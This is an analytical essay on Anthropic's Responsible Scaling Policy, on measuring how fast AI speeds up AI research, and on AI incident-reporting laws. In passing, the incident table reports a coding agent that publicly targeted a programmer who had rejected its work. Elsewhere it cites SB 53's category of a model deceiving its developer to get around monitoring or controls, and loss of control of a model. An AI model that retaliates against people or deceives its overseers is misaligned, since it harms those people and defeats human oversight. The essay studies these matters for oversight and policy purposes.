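Independent scientists detected the illegal CFC-11 because they could measure it in the air. Outsiders can test an AI model once a company releases it, but before that they usually depend on the company's own measurements. AI companies also wrote the first rules about how to respond to those measurements. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, published the earliest set, the Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023. One of its thresholds now concerns how much AI speeds up AI research, a quantity that rises gradually.

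### If-then commitments

A capability threshold is a level of AI ability at which a developer's policy calls for stronger safeguards. Under Anthropic's 2023 policy, if a model could help people make biological weapons, for example, the company had to adopt stricter protections against misuse and against theft of the model's weights, the numbers needed to run a copy. Anthropic grouped these protections into AI Safety Levels, or ASLs. It defined ASL-2 and the stricter ASL-3 but left ASL-4 and above largely undefined because it did not yet know what models at those levels would be like. If Anthropic could not put the required protections in place in time, it would pause.

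This was a trigger because it specified what action would follow if a threshold was crossed, and who would take it. But the same company set the threshold, measured whether it had been crossed, and would have to bear the burden of acting.

Anthropic (2026) says it hoped the policy would push its own staff to finish safeguards on time and that other companies would copy it. Reaching a threshold was also meant to help people agree on the danger, as a focusing event does, but without a disaster. Anthropic would adopt the safeguards itself, then use its evidence to persuade governments and rivals to require them too. The highest thresholds would call for protections that no company could manage alone, but Anthropic hoped that by then the world "would clearly see the dangers".

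### The zone of ambiguity

In February 2026 Anthropic judged that its Responsible Scaling Policy had only partly worked. OpenAI and Google DeepMind had adopted similar policies within months, and the ASL-3 standard had led Anthropic to build better filters for dangerous requests. But the policy's capability thresholds had created little agreement, because it was often unclear whether a model had passed one.

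Biology was Anthropic's main example. Its models had enough knowledge to pass most of the tests it could run quickly, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but those tests weren't enough to argue strongly that the risk was high. Anthropic called this a "zone of ambiguity". It supported a large laboratory trial to get better evidence, but the results were also ambiguous, and such trials take so long that more powerful models are available before they finish.

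Anthropic put ASL-3 safeguards in place in May 2025 as a precaution, without being sure that it needed them. By its own account the cost was reasonable. But a company that admits it isn't sure has a weak case for asking its rivals to do the same. Governments moved slowly, and the American government became more interested in competitiveness and growth than in safety. (California, New York and the European Union did start to require companies to publish safety frameworks.)

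Anthropic published this account on the day it loosened the policy, so it had a motive to describe the old rules as unworkable. The ambiguity is still believable. Nobody can directly observe how much a model would help a would-be attacker, just as nobody could count the cod, and the quick tests stop being informative once every new model passes them.

### What version 3.0 removed and added

Version 3.0 took effect on 24 February 2026. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, which Williams and Freund wrote for GovAI, an AI policy research institute, compares it with the old policy. Anthropic kept the ASL-3 safeguards but removed the language implying that it would pause if it could not keep risks acceptably low. It also moved its most demanding protections, such as security strong enough to stop a foreign state from stealing a model, to a list of industry-wide recommendations. Anthropic argued that a company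 that stopped alone would fall behind less careful ones.

To compensate, Anthropic promised to publish more information. It would release a Risk Report every three to six months, covering some models that it uses only internally, and a Frontier Safety Roadmap, a list of nonbinding goals on which it grades itself.

Williams and Freund were critical of the change at first but ended up mildly in favour of it. They think it makes Anthropic more likely to release a model that poses unacceptable risks. A report that calls the risk too high but still justifies going ahead will get less of a reaction than a pause, which would have been a credible signal of danger. Other companies might use the change as an excuse to weaken their own policies without publishing anything extra. Anthropic also still largely assesses its own work.

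On the other hand, Williams and Freund had always doubted that Anthropic would pause. A footnote in the old policy allowed the company to lower its safeguards if a competitor was about to pass the same threshold without equivalent protections. They would rather have an honest policy than a promise that the company won't keep.

They also report Anthropic's argument that if declaring a threshold passed means very costly safeguards or even a pause, a company has a reason not to declare it, and the public may get a misleading picture of the risk. A fisheries minister who would have to close the fishery has a similar reason to hope for a good stock estimate. This is a real problem, but reducing the consequences of passing a threshold is an odd way to solve it, because the threshold was meant to trigger a strong response. Another solution would be to have someone outside the company judge whether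 the threshold has been passed.

The later versions made smaller changes. In April, Anthropic clarified its definition of faster AI research, and later that month it gave the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that helps oversee the company, the power to request outside reviews of Risk Reports. In May, it revised one of the thresholds for biological and chemical weapons (Anthropic, 2026). Version 3.4 took effect in July and was still current when Anthropic last updated its policy page, on 2 December (Anthropic, 2026). In this version, Anthropic makes a limited commitment to delay if it has, or is about to have, a model past the AI research threshold and has clear evidence that no competitor is close. The delay would last until Anthropic can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained.

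### Two years of progress in one

Anthropic watches AI research because faster research could bring on all the other dangers sooner. From March 2025, its policy had two thresholds for this. The lower one was a model's ability to fully automate the work of an entry-level remote researcher at Anthropic. The upper one was a dramatic acceleration, which Anthropic took to mean two years of progress at the 2018 to 2024 pace happening in one year.

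On 10 February 2026 Anthropic announced that its new model, Claude Opus 4.6, had not passed the lower threshold, but that confidently ruling this out was becoming harder and required "assessments that are more subjective than we would like". Two weeks later, version 3.0 of the policy kept only the upper threshold, removing the lower one that served as an early warning just as Anthropic's models were getting close to it. Anthropic had not ignored the problem, since it had already promised to report on the risk of sabotage by each new model clearly more capable than Opus 4.5, the predecessor of Opus 4.6.

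Under the current wording of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the company can meet the threshold in two ways. One is to have models that could replace all its research scientists and engineers at no more than five times the cost. The other is to "observe or expect" progress at twice the normal rate, if automation is plausibly a substantial part of the reason and the trend seems likely to lead to even greater acceleration.

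Doubling the rate of progress means fitting two years of progress into one. Suppose a company triples the computing power it uses for training each year, and better algorithms make each unit of that power three times as useful. Its effective computing power then grows by a factor of 3 × 3 = 9 each year. At double the rate, it would grow by a factor of 9 × 9 = 81 each year.

The baseline is either the rate Anthropic would expect without much help from AI or the fastest rate it has sustained without such help over at least three generations of models, whichever is faster. This is better than a moving average, because help from AI can't raise it. But somebody has to decide when AI began to help significantly. In August 2026 Anthropic was fairly confident that its speed-up in 2025 had come from other causes. If so, the faster pace of 2025 could count towards the baseline, and AI would have to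 double that pace.

### A factor of 1.97

In its first Risk Report, in February 2026, Anthropic concluded that its models posed very little risk of catastrophe through automated research. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, reviewed that part of the report and agreed with the conclusion but found the evidence inadequate (METR, 2026). Anthropic had relied partly on a staff survey with a small sample and coarse questions, and had counted one missing answer as a no. METR also thought Anthropic had overlooked how much AI could speed up research before fully automating it.

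In its August report, Anthropic wrote that AI was making its research significantly faster but not yet twice as fast. The company was less confident of this than before because its most concrete tests had begun to "saturate", according to Benzinga (2026). A test saturates when models score so close to the maximum that it can no longer measure further improvement.

Anthropic was less sure in the confidential version. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that Anthropic's central estimate of the speed-up was just below two, and that Anthropic thought this more likely too high than too low, but wrote that it seemed plausible "we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR calculated that one of the leading indicators implied a factor of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have told the public more than "less than two".

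In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR found it plausible that Anthropic's models had already crossed the threshold by 15 July, although it agreed that the risk of catastrophe from them was low. Most of the relevant researchers at both organisations leaned towards thinking that the models had not crossed the threshold.

Nobody can measure the speed-up of AI research precisely enough to tell 1.97 from 2. With a single cut-off, that difference still determines whether the threshold counts as crossed, and an organisation that reports on itself can choose the more comfortable answer without saying anything false. In hunger assessments, too, an unusually large number of results fall just short of the threshold for urgent action.

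### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

METR also ran a much larger investigation, described in Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). The equivalent of two and a half full-time staff worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October, interviewing about 15 employees and studying internal data on test scores, computing power, staff numbers and AI use. METR accepted no payment, though Anthropic gave it free use of its models for the work.

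Chan and Huamani (2026), in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*, wrote for the Associated Press that Anthropic was developing its systems "around twice as quickly" as a year earlier. This fairly summarises METR's central finding, which concerned well-specified tasks. On an index that combines many test scores, Anthropic's models had improved 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they had from March 2024 to October 2025 (95 per cent confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8).

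The result depends on the method. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, notes that other ways of analysing the tests give estimates from 1.1 to 2.9, and that the estimate falls to 1.4 when METR includes models from other companies. METR offered two explanations for the lower figure. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which would exaggerate its later progress, or its models may be less tuned to the tests than its competitors' are. METR would not be surprised if the true figure were nearer 1.3 or 3.

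The researchers were confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain the acceleration. They guessed that AI accounted for about 80 per cent of it, but thought other causes had probably mattered more in late 2025.

Readers can't check much of this. Anthropic could redact anything that was not already public, and METR could disclose that it had done so. *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, because the information could speed up other AI developers. This is a respectable reason, particularly for anyone who thinks AI is already advancing too fast, but it also means that the stronger the evidence of acceleration is, the less likely the public is to see it.

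Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that including Anthropic's newest internal models also raised the estimate, from about 1.7 to about 1.9. (RSI is recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems.) Someone who looked only at public models could reasonably have seen one big jump and an otherwise unchanged pace. Mowshowitz adds that METR's team had not expected much acceleration.

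### Declaring the threshold passed

Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public at the time, so it had to describe its risks to investors. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) compares three versions of the company's prospectus. On 26 October, Anthropic warned that it might not identify a significant acceleration until after it had occurred. On 2 November, it added that this had happened to it before, and that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. On 10 November, it wrote that it had determined "we have met this threshold". It based this determination on what it expected from future models and on its overall rate of progress, not on what it had observed from current models.

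A day earlier, Anthropic had written in its technical report on Claude Mythos 5.2, its newest released model, that the model did not meet the threshold, "though this assessment is uncertain". Both statements can be true because either an expected or an observed doubling counts under the policy.

Acting on a forecast allows an earlier response than waiting for test scores, which are a lagging indicator because the research behind a model is finished by the time anyone tests it. Donors who waited for high death rates in Somalia in 2011 also relied on a lagging indicator. But a forecast is harder for outsiders to check. Anthropic has not said which future models it has in mind, how much acceleration it expects from them or when, and it redacted its forecasts, among other material, from METR's report.

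The declaration commits Anthropic to keeping central records of all critical AI development and using AI to search them for security threats and suspicious behaviour by staff or AI systems. It also commits the company to ambitious research on security, systematic checks of how its models behave, and Risk Reports on its progress. Some of this was already under way. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* records that by 6 October, a month before the declaration and nearly three months ahead of schedule, the company had finished an automated system for finding ways around its own safeguards.

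Nothing on the list requires Anthropic to slow down. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, had called in September for the whole industry to improve its models more slowly, but the company does not think slowing down alone would be useful. Two days after the declaration, Zinner could find no separate announcement of it on the company's website. Anthropic said it was still "evaluating the implications" and that more reports would follow.

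The declaration may not even require an outside review. The policy requires one when a heavily redacted Risk Report covers a "highly capable" model, meaning one that Anthropic concludes has crossed the AI research threshold. But the company has declared the threshold met without naming any model that crossed it. It has kept a lot of discretion, as the bank regulators did with their capital buffer.

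The episode gives some support to the argument about incentives, since Anthropic declared a threshold passed less than nine months after it removed the most burdensome consequences of passing one. But there are other possible explanations. The evidence had become stronger, and METR published its findings around the time the prospectus changed. Investors can also sue a company that leaves a known risk out of its prospectus, and that threat may have made Anthropic more candid than its safety policy did.

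### Time horizons

Many people outside the companies follow AI progress through METR's time horizons. Kwa, West and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks*, introduced the measure. They timed skilled people on a range of tasks, mostly in software, and then gave the same tasks to AI models. A model's time horizon is the length of task, in skilled-human time, that it completes half the time. The calculation fits a curve of roughly this form:

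chance of success = 1 / (1 + (t / h)^s)

Here t is how long a task takes a person, h is the model's time horizon, and s is how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, the model's chance of success is one half.

In March 2025 the best models had a horizon of about an hour. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty et al., 2026), METR's 20 November update, reports that horizons are doubling about every 3.6 months and that public models reach up to 27 hours on a new set of harder tasks. Growing from one hour to 27 in 20 months takes about 4.75 doublings, or one every 4.2 months, so the recent pace is a little faster than the average, though the tasks have changed.

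A time horizon that doubles every 3.6 months would grow tenfold in a year, and by a factor of 1.8 to 3.2 in the three to six months between two of Anthropic's Risk Reports. In October 2024, the company lengthened the interval between its tests from three months to six, after running one round three days late. It understandably wanted to avoid rushed tests, but at the current pace the three extra months allow time for nearly one more doubling.

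Measurement is also getting harder. Most of METR's original tasks took people eight hours or less, which is why METR (2026) had already revised the set once. If a model completes 18 of 20 eight-hour tasks and s is 1, the curve gives a horizon of 72 hours. One more success raises the estimate to 152 hours. With the original 18 successes and an s of 1.6, the estimate is only about 32 hours. When a model succeeds at nearly everything, its estimated horizon depends mostly on luck and on the assumed shape of the curve.

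Longer tasks fix this, but they are expensive. METR would have to pay for 3,200 hours of skilled work to have two specialists each complete 50 new 32-hour tasks. At the current pace of progress, the new tasks would be too easy for models within a year or so.

Tasks with checkable answers are the easiest to score, but they are also the ones companies can train models on most effectively. METR therefore added tasks that need judgement. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that models designed new tests of AI for METR's staff to grade, and the staff found none of them useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Sayash Kapoor, who co-wrote the essay on AI as normal technology, welcomed the new tasks and was not surprised by the results.

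Critics also object to what people infer from the graph. Transformer's *Against the METR graph* notes that people often share it as evidence that AI may soon replace a large proportion of knowledge workers. But the headline figure is the length of tasks on which a model fails half the time, a failure rate few employers would accept. If s is 1, a model with a 27-hour horizon succeeds 80 per cent of the time on tasks of about seven hours, and 99 per cent of the time on tasks of about 16 minutes.

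The horizon also depends on whose time is measured. Kwa and colleagues found that on some of METR's own software problems, outside contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the staff who maintained the code. A 27-hour horizon could therefore be as short as one and a half to five hours if measured by the time an employee who knows the work would take. This comparison was small and may not apply to the newer tasks. It also casts more doubt on the length of the horizon than on its trend, because the horizon doubles just as often if the ratio stays the same.

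### Measuring automation directly

Test scores show how capable the models are, but Anthropic's threshold also depends on what AI contributes to the research. The most direct approach is to measure that contribution inside the company.

Anthropic published one such figure in *When AI builds itself*, which reports that its engineers each contributed eight times as much code a day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021 to 2024. The company calls this "almost certainly an overstatement" of the productivity gain, since more code is not necessarily better code. Kwa (2026), who led METR's original study of time horizons, argued that standard economic models still imply that coding tools alone had more than doubled researchers' effective output. The argument assumes that the new code is as good and as concise as the old, and some of Kwa's colleagues disagree with the conclusion.

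Asking staff is easier but less reliable. In a METR trial in 2025, experienced programmers thought AI had made them about 20 per cent faster when it had made them 19 per cent slower. The tools have improved greatly since then, but people may be no better at judging their own speed. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* finds it very unlikely that a reported fourfold gain in productivity helped as much as every employee working four times as fast would have.

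Even an accurate figure for researchers would not measure the quantity in the policy. *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) explains why. Suppose the company's effective computing power normally grows ninefold a year, threefold from more computing power and threefold from better algorithms. To make two years of normal progress in one, it must grow 81-fold (9 × 9). If computing power still grows only threefold, algorithms must contribute the remaining 27-fold (81 / 3). That is three years of normal algorithmic progress (3 × 3 × 3), so algorithms must improve three times as fast as usual.

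Researchers also need computing power for experiments. If labour and experiments matter equally, and progress on algorithms varies with the square root of each, then tripling progress with the same experimental resources takes 3² = 9 times as much labour. Cotra estimates that it takes four to nine times as much, and perhaps ten after allowing for easy discoveries running out. So a company could truthfully report that its researchers were working four times as fast and still be short of the threshold. Anthropic's staff informally report a gain of about twelve times.

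A few days before Anthropic's declaration, Cotra, who works at METR but not on its Anthropic investigation, concluded that the company had already passed its threshold. The model is very simple, and its answer depends heavily on the balance between labour and experiments. If experiments matter more, researchers need an even larger speed-up to double overall progress.

A company could collect better indicators than lines of code. It could record what share of research tasks AI completes without help, how researchers divide their time between doing work and checking it, and how much computing power goes to experiments that AI designed. It could also track how much AI-written code is used without anyone reading it first, which would show whether human review is keeping up. After the February report, METR similarly recommended larger and more detailed staff surveys, along with other evidence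 that would give earlier warning. Nearly all of these figures would come from the company itself, so they would need an outside check.

### Looking for a break in the trend

Outsiders can do something simpler with public test scores, which is to ask whether progress has changed pace. One way is to fit a line that may bend at some date, T:

score(t) = a + b × t + c × max(0, t − T)

The score rises by b a month before T and by b + c a month afterwards. If c is clearly above zero, progress has sped up, and if c equals b, the rate of progress has doubled.

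Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, tested whether progress had accelerated on several measures. It found acceleration on three, mostly in programming and mathematics, where companies have concentrated their training. It found none on another, WeirdML V2, but had little chance of detecting a change there because it had only about a year of scores from before the arrival of reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering.

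Larger changes are detected sooner. Suppose an index normally rises by one point a month, single readings scatter around the trend with a standard deviation of four points, and the pace suddenly doubles. The index then moves one point further above the old trend each month. Leaving out chance variation, a single-reading alarm set at three standard deviations goes off in month 13, and a cumulative sum chart with the settings used for hospital deaths goes off in month 8. An analyst who fits the bending line finds c more than two standard errors above zero in month 6, although this looser standard would give more false alarms. If the pace rises by only 30 per cent, the line-fitting test takes 13 months.

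These figures assume that the analyst knows the old trend exactly and knows when to look for a change, so real tests would take longer to detect one. The analyst also has to keep the old trend fixed, because refitting it each month to the previous year's scores would soon hide the change, as a moving average does.

A break in the trend doesn't show what caused it either. Companies might have bought more computing power, or trained their models harder on the skills being tested. Anthropic's threshold requires that automation plausibly explain a substantial part of the change. According to Cotra, METR's reasons for attributing most of the change to AI are among the passages Anthropic redacted.

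## AI incident-reporting laws and harms with no single incident

The law now requires AI developers to tell a government when their models cause certain kinds of harm. The two main laws are California's SB 53, in force since 1 January 2026, and the European Union's AI Act. Both mostly cover events that a developer can date and describe, but many gradual harms never produce such an event.

SB 53 applies to companies that have trained, or begun to train, a model using more than 10²⁶ computing operations. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) lists four kinds of "critical safety incident":

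- unauthorised access to a model's weights, or changing or stealing them, that results in death or bodily injury
- harm from a catastrophic risk that has materialised
- loss of control of a model that causes death or bodily injury
- a model deceiving its developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk.

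A catastrophic risk is a risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or doing more than $1 billion of damage, in a single incident. The model must also have given expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, escaped the control of its developer or user, or carried out a cyberattack or a crime such as murder or theft without meaningful human oversight.

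Under California's SB 53, a developer has 15 days from discovering an incident to report it to the state's Office of Emergency Services. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer must tell a suitable authority within 24 hours. Large developers, those with revenue above $500 million a year, face penalties of up to $1 million per violation. They must also send the state summaries of any assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use of their models, normally every three months. This requirement is the part of the law best suited to detecting gradual change, because it applies even when no incident has occurred.

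New York and Illinois have passed similar laws that take effect on 1 January 2027 and allow only 72 hours for a report, according to METR (2026).

### What Europe requires, and when

The AI Act has separate reporting duties for general-purpose models and for high-risk systems. Developers of the most powerful general-purpose models have had to report serious incidents since August 2025, and the EU's AI Office has been able to enforce this since August 2026. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have signed a Code of Practice that gives them two days to report a serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death, and fifteen for serious harm to health, fundamental rights, property or the environment.

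High-risk systems include software that screens job applicants or assesses borrowers. Article 73 of the Act requires their providers to report any "serious incident". The definition, in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), covers an incident or malfunction that directly or indirectly leads to:

- a death or serious harm to someone's health
- a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure
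- an infringement of obligations under EU law intended to protect fundamental rights
- serious harm to property or the environment.

The usual deadline is again 15 days, but it drops to ten for a death and two for a critical infrastructure incident or a "widespread infringement" that affects people in several countries.

The start date of this duty is less clear. In July 2026, the *Digital Omnibus on AI* (European Parliament and Council of the EU, 2026) postponed the main requirements for high-risk systems to 2 December 2027, or 2 August 2028 for systems built into products such as medical devices. It left the date for Article 73 unchanged, so the duty has formally applied since August 2026. But it also delayed the rules that determine which systems are high-risk, so Article 73 seems to have nothing to apply to yet. The law firm Pinsent Masons counted incident reporting among the delayed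 rules.

According to the European Commission's *Draft Guidance Article 73 AI Act* (2025), one purpose of Article 73 is to give authorities early warning of "potentially harmful patterns". Such patterns may be hard to detect from reports about single incidents.

### Eight criteria and ten incidents

Gomez, Harré and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-testing AI incident escalation*, designed a framework for deciding which AI incidents need an international response, tried it on ten cases, and compared it with the laws. An assessor works through eight criteria in order:

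1. Was AI a cause?
2. Do existing laws exclude this area, as many do for military uses?
3. Did a model help with a weapon of mass destruction, did its weights leak, or did its developer lose control of it? If so, escalate at once.
4. Does the incident share a root cause with others in a set period? If so, assess them together.
5. What kind of harm occurred, and did it reach level 4 (severe) or 5 (catastrophic)?
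6. Does containing it take international coordination?
7. Does permanent damage in one country affect others?
8. Was it a near miss that revealed a weakness elsewhere?

Each incident goes into one of three groups. "Escalate" means countries need to coordinate, "alert" means they should share information or offer support, and "discard" means no international response is needed.

| Incident | Outcome |
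|---|---|
| Chinese state-linked hackers used Anthropic's Claude Code for espionage | Escalate |
| Users of the chatbot Grok made sexualised fake images of real people | Escalate |
| Moltbook, a platform for AI agents, exposed 1.5 million access tokens | Alert |
| Chatbot users suffered psychological harm | Escalate |
| A coding agent publicly targeted a programmer who had rejected its work | Alert |
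| Police in India stopped an alleged ricin plot, with AI's role unconfirmed | Discard |
| Israel's military reportedly used AI to identify targets | Discard |
| OpenAI allegedly did not warn police about a user who later carried out a school shooting | Discard |
| Russian military intelligence ran influence campaigns with AI-made news | Escalate |
| A pro-Russian network planted disinformation in AI training data | Escalate |

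Some of these outcomes are debatable. The first criterion excludes the school shooting because AI did not cause it, but a safety regulator would presumably want to know about a warning that a company saw and did not pass on.

The study is also weaker evidence than its title suggests. The researchers tested their own framework on ten cases they had picked to cover particular kinds of risk, and they judged the results themselves. They acknowledge that other assessors might have decided differently. The ten cases also can't show how many false alarms the framework would give if applied to every reported incident, whereas the Shipman researchers could at least count the innocent doctors they flagged. The study's criticisms of the laws rest mainly on the laws' text, so readers can check them without relying on the ten verdicts.

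### Waiting for confirmed harm

Suppose thieves copy the weights of a frontier model. The developer may notice within hours, but the thieves will use the model on their own computers, perhaps months later. Under SB 53 the theft becomes reportable only if it results in death or bodily injury, and the developer is badly placed to find out about either. (Gomez and colleagues quote a slightly wider definition that includes property damage. It comes from the law's whistleblower section and does not apply to the reporting duty.)

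Companies that signed the European Code must report a serious cybersecurity breach within five days, and METR lists the theft of weights as an example. Gomez and colleagues therefore go too far when they conclude that SB 53's clause on deceptive models is the only current trigger that does not require confirmed harm. Still, it is odd that California requires a stolen model to have hurt someone before the theft must be reported, because by then the best chance to contain the model has probably gone.

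The proposed remedy comes from the International Health Regulations, the World Health Organization's rules on reporting disease. A country must immediately report even a single case of smallpox, SARS or a new human influenza. Gomez and colleagues would require the same immediate reporting for an AI event if there is little time to intervene, severe and irreversible harm is likely, and nobody can see both the cause and the eventual damage. The list of such events has to stay short, or officials will get too many reports that need no action. This remedy also does little for slow hazards, because it still requires an event to report.

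### Moderate images, severe total

In the Grok case, thousands of people who had no contact with one another used the chatbot's image generator to make sexualised pictures of real people, including children, without their consent. Gomez and colleagues cite an estimate by the research group AI Forensics that users were making about 6,700 images an hour at the peak.

A single image might score 2 or 3 on the five-point severity scale, which is below the level for escalation. An assessor who scores each image separately will therefore escalate none of them, however many there are. Under the fourth criterion, the assessor can treat the images as one case because they have a common cause, a tool that produced them on request. Together they reach level 4 or 5 and spread across borders, so the case escalates.

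The paper contradicts itself on this point. In another passage, the same case reaches only level 3, in several categories of harm at once, and the scale has no way to combine categories. The scale's descriptions of severe harm also do not obviously cover distress or loss of dignity, which were the main injuries. So grouping the images may not be enough if the scale does not cover the harm.

SB 53 has no provision for adding incidents together, and its definition of catastrophic risk refers to "a single incident". European law goes a little further toward covering accumulated harms than Gomez and colleagues say. The European Commission's draft would make a rights violation reportable only if it significantly interferes with people's rights on a large scale, and one of its examples is a biometric system that often misidentifies people of different ethnic backgrounds, a pattern nobody could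 find in one mistaken match. The rule on widespread infringements helps less, because such an infringement must also qualify as a serious incident. The rule shortens the deadline for harms that are already reportable but does not make small ones reportable.

The EU's law on digital resilience in finance, known as DORA, has a clearer rule that banks and other financial firms must combine related IT failures with the same root cause. One of its thresholds is 100,000 affected clients. If a faulty update caused six failures that each affected a different 20,000 clients, no single failure would pass that threshold, but the total of 120,000 would.

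Someone also has to receive enough reports to see the connection between them. Under Article 73, providers report to the authority of the country where the incident occurred, so 27 national authorities could each receive one or two reports of the same fault. The Digital Omnibus partly fixes this by sending most reports to the AI Office when one company makes both the underlying model and the high-risk system, or when the system is part of a very large online platform. Even perfect data from AI companies would not have been enough to expose the Russian influence campaigns, which intelligence agencies, journalists and media auditors uncovered by other means.

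In response to sexualised deepfakes, the EU has banned companies since 2 December 2026 from selling or offering AI systems that are meant to make such images without consent, or that foreseeably do so and lack adequate safeguards. The ban applies regardless of how severe each image is or how many there are. But outsiders could see and count the images from Grok, which they can't do with private conversations.

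### Limits that nobody can test

A developer can't easily check its records for "the infringement of obligations under Union law intended to protect fundamental rights". Somebody would first have to list those obligations, decide what would infringe each one, and work out what an infringement would look like in the developer's data. The Commission's draft narrows the phrase to large-scale violations without giving a number. It is more specific about property damage, which should exceed 5 per cent of the purchase price.

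California's SB 53, by contrast, sets clear but very high thresholds for a catastrophe. Gomez and colleagues give the example of a cyberattack that exposes 10,000 users and causes documented psychological harm. It wouldn't count as a catastrophe unless it also seriously injured more than 50 people or did $1 billion of damage. The espionage campaign that used Claude Code was the study's clearest case for escalation, but a similar campaign would normally have to meet the same thresholds.

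DORA's limits are measurable and much lower. Besides the limit on clients, they cover how long a failure lasts (more than 24 hours), how many member states it affects (at least two) and how much it costs (more than €100,000). A bank can check all of these from its own records within days. Legislators may have used deaths and dollar amounts because psychological harm has no such obvious unit.

### When the harm never stops

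A standing condition is an ongoing, low-severity harm that affects a large population but involves no single incident to report. Gomez and colleagues' examples are psychological harm from chatbots, cumulative manipulation, and the gradual loss of reliable information. Their main evidence that such conditions already exist is OpenAI's figures on distressed ChatGPT users.

Incident rules fit these harms poorly at every stage. A 15-day deadline runs from the day the developer discovers the incident, but an ongoing condition has no single day of discovery. The European Code requires updates at least every four weeks until an incident is resolved, and a final report within 60 days after that. If a harm continues for as long as people use the product, the developer would have to file updates indefinitely and a final report would never come due.

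The test of causation also often can't be applied. The Commission's draft counts a malfunction as a cause if the harm would not, or probably would not, have happened without it. Among hundreds of millions of people, many will become seriously distressed in any given week whether or not they talk to a chatbot, so it is often impossible to tell whether a particular person would have become distressed without it. It may still be possible to estimate how many more people are distressed than expected, much as Richard Baker estimated the excess deaths among Shipman's patients before anyone had examined every case.

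An incident rule can only classify a harm as reportable or not, and a standing condition always gets the same classification. If regulators decide that the total harm is severe enough to report, it will still be severe enough every week after that. Officials learn nothing from constant alerts, just as donors learned nothing from a map of Somalia that was painted red every year. If regulators decide that the harm doesn't count, the rule never applies, even if the harm doubles.

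### Setting a tolerance

Gomez and colleagues propose watching for changes in the rate of harm instead. A tolerance is an agreed limit on how far an ongoing harm may rise above its baseline before someone must act. Banks already track fraud losses this way because they can't eliminate fraud but can notice when it becomes unusually common.

The numbers in this example are invented. Suppose regulators and companies agree on what counts as a "crisis conversation", and that over the past year 50 of every 100,000 weekly users of a chatbot had one. The company must notify the regulator and investigate if the rate goes above 65 in any week, or stays above 55 for four weeks in a row. If the rate is still above 55 four weeks later, the company must undo its latest change to the model. The company releases a new version at the start of week 4.

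| Week | Users (millions) | Users with a crisis conversation | Per 100,000 users |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10.0 | 5,000 | 50 |
| 2 | 10.4 | 5,304 | 51 |
| 3 | 10.8 | 5,616 | 52 |
| 4 | 11.0 | 6,160 | 56 |
| 5 | 11.2 | 6,384 | 57 |
| 6 | 11.5 | 6,440 | 56 |
| 7 | 12.0 | 6,960 | 58 |

No week comes near 65, but week 7 is the fourth in a row above 55, so the company has to act. About 960 more people had a crisis conversation that week than the baseline would predict. The number of cases has grown by 39 per cent since week 1, but about half of that is because the chatbot has more users, and the rate has risen by 16 per cent. (A cumulative sum chart could detect a smaller rise than this rule does.)

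Random variation is much less of a problem here than it was with Shipman. In a population of 10 million users, 5,000 cases would vary by only about 71 from week to week, or 0.7 per 100,000. A company with 100,000 users would expect 50 cases, give or take seven, and could easily miss a 16 per cent rise. Small companies would have to pool their data. Even at a large company, the rate might rise because of a frightening news story or an influx of teenagers, so passing the limit is a reason to investigate but does not prove the model is at fault.

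The choice of baseline matters as much here as it did for bank credit and cod. If the company recalculates the baseline every year, a slow rise may never pass the limit. Harm can also grow while the rate stays steady. If the number of users doubled and the rate stayed at 50 per 100,000, twice as many people would have crisis conversations, but the rate would not pass the limit. A sensible rule would therefore limit the total as well. If measurement starts when millions of people already use the product, the baseline includes any harm it was already doing. NASA's satellite similarly started measuring Antarctic ozone after the decline had begun.

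### Obstacles to using tolerances

The companies do not yet measure the same things. OpenAI counts users who show possible signs of a mental health emergency, while Anthropic counts conversations that might undermine a user's judgement or independence, so a regulator can't add or compare the figures. Both companies have published one-off studies, but monitoring harm against a tolerance requires a continuous series of measurements. Gomez and colleagues note that banks could monitor their operational losses against tolerances only after international rules gave them common categories. There is also no accepted way to assess the larger risks. The European Code calls for "state of the art" methods, but *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) reports that experts do not agree on what those are.

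AI companies own nearly all the data, and they have the least reason to report bad news. A company could lower its reported rate of harm by making its chatbot safer, or by adjusting the software that classifies conversations. It might also avoid looking for harm, since a company that measures carefully will find more than one that doesn't.

California has few ways to catch this. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) argues that enforcement will depend on media reports, whistleblowers and the attorney general's suspicions. The public can also report incidents through the Cal OES website, but officials have to review only developers' reports. Illinois will require yearly independent audits from 2028. These will check whether a company followed its own procedures, so an auditor would not necessarily recalculate a rate of harm.

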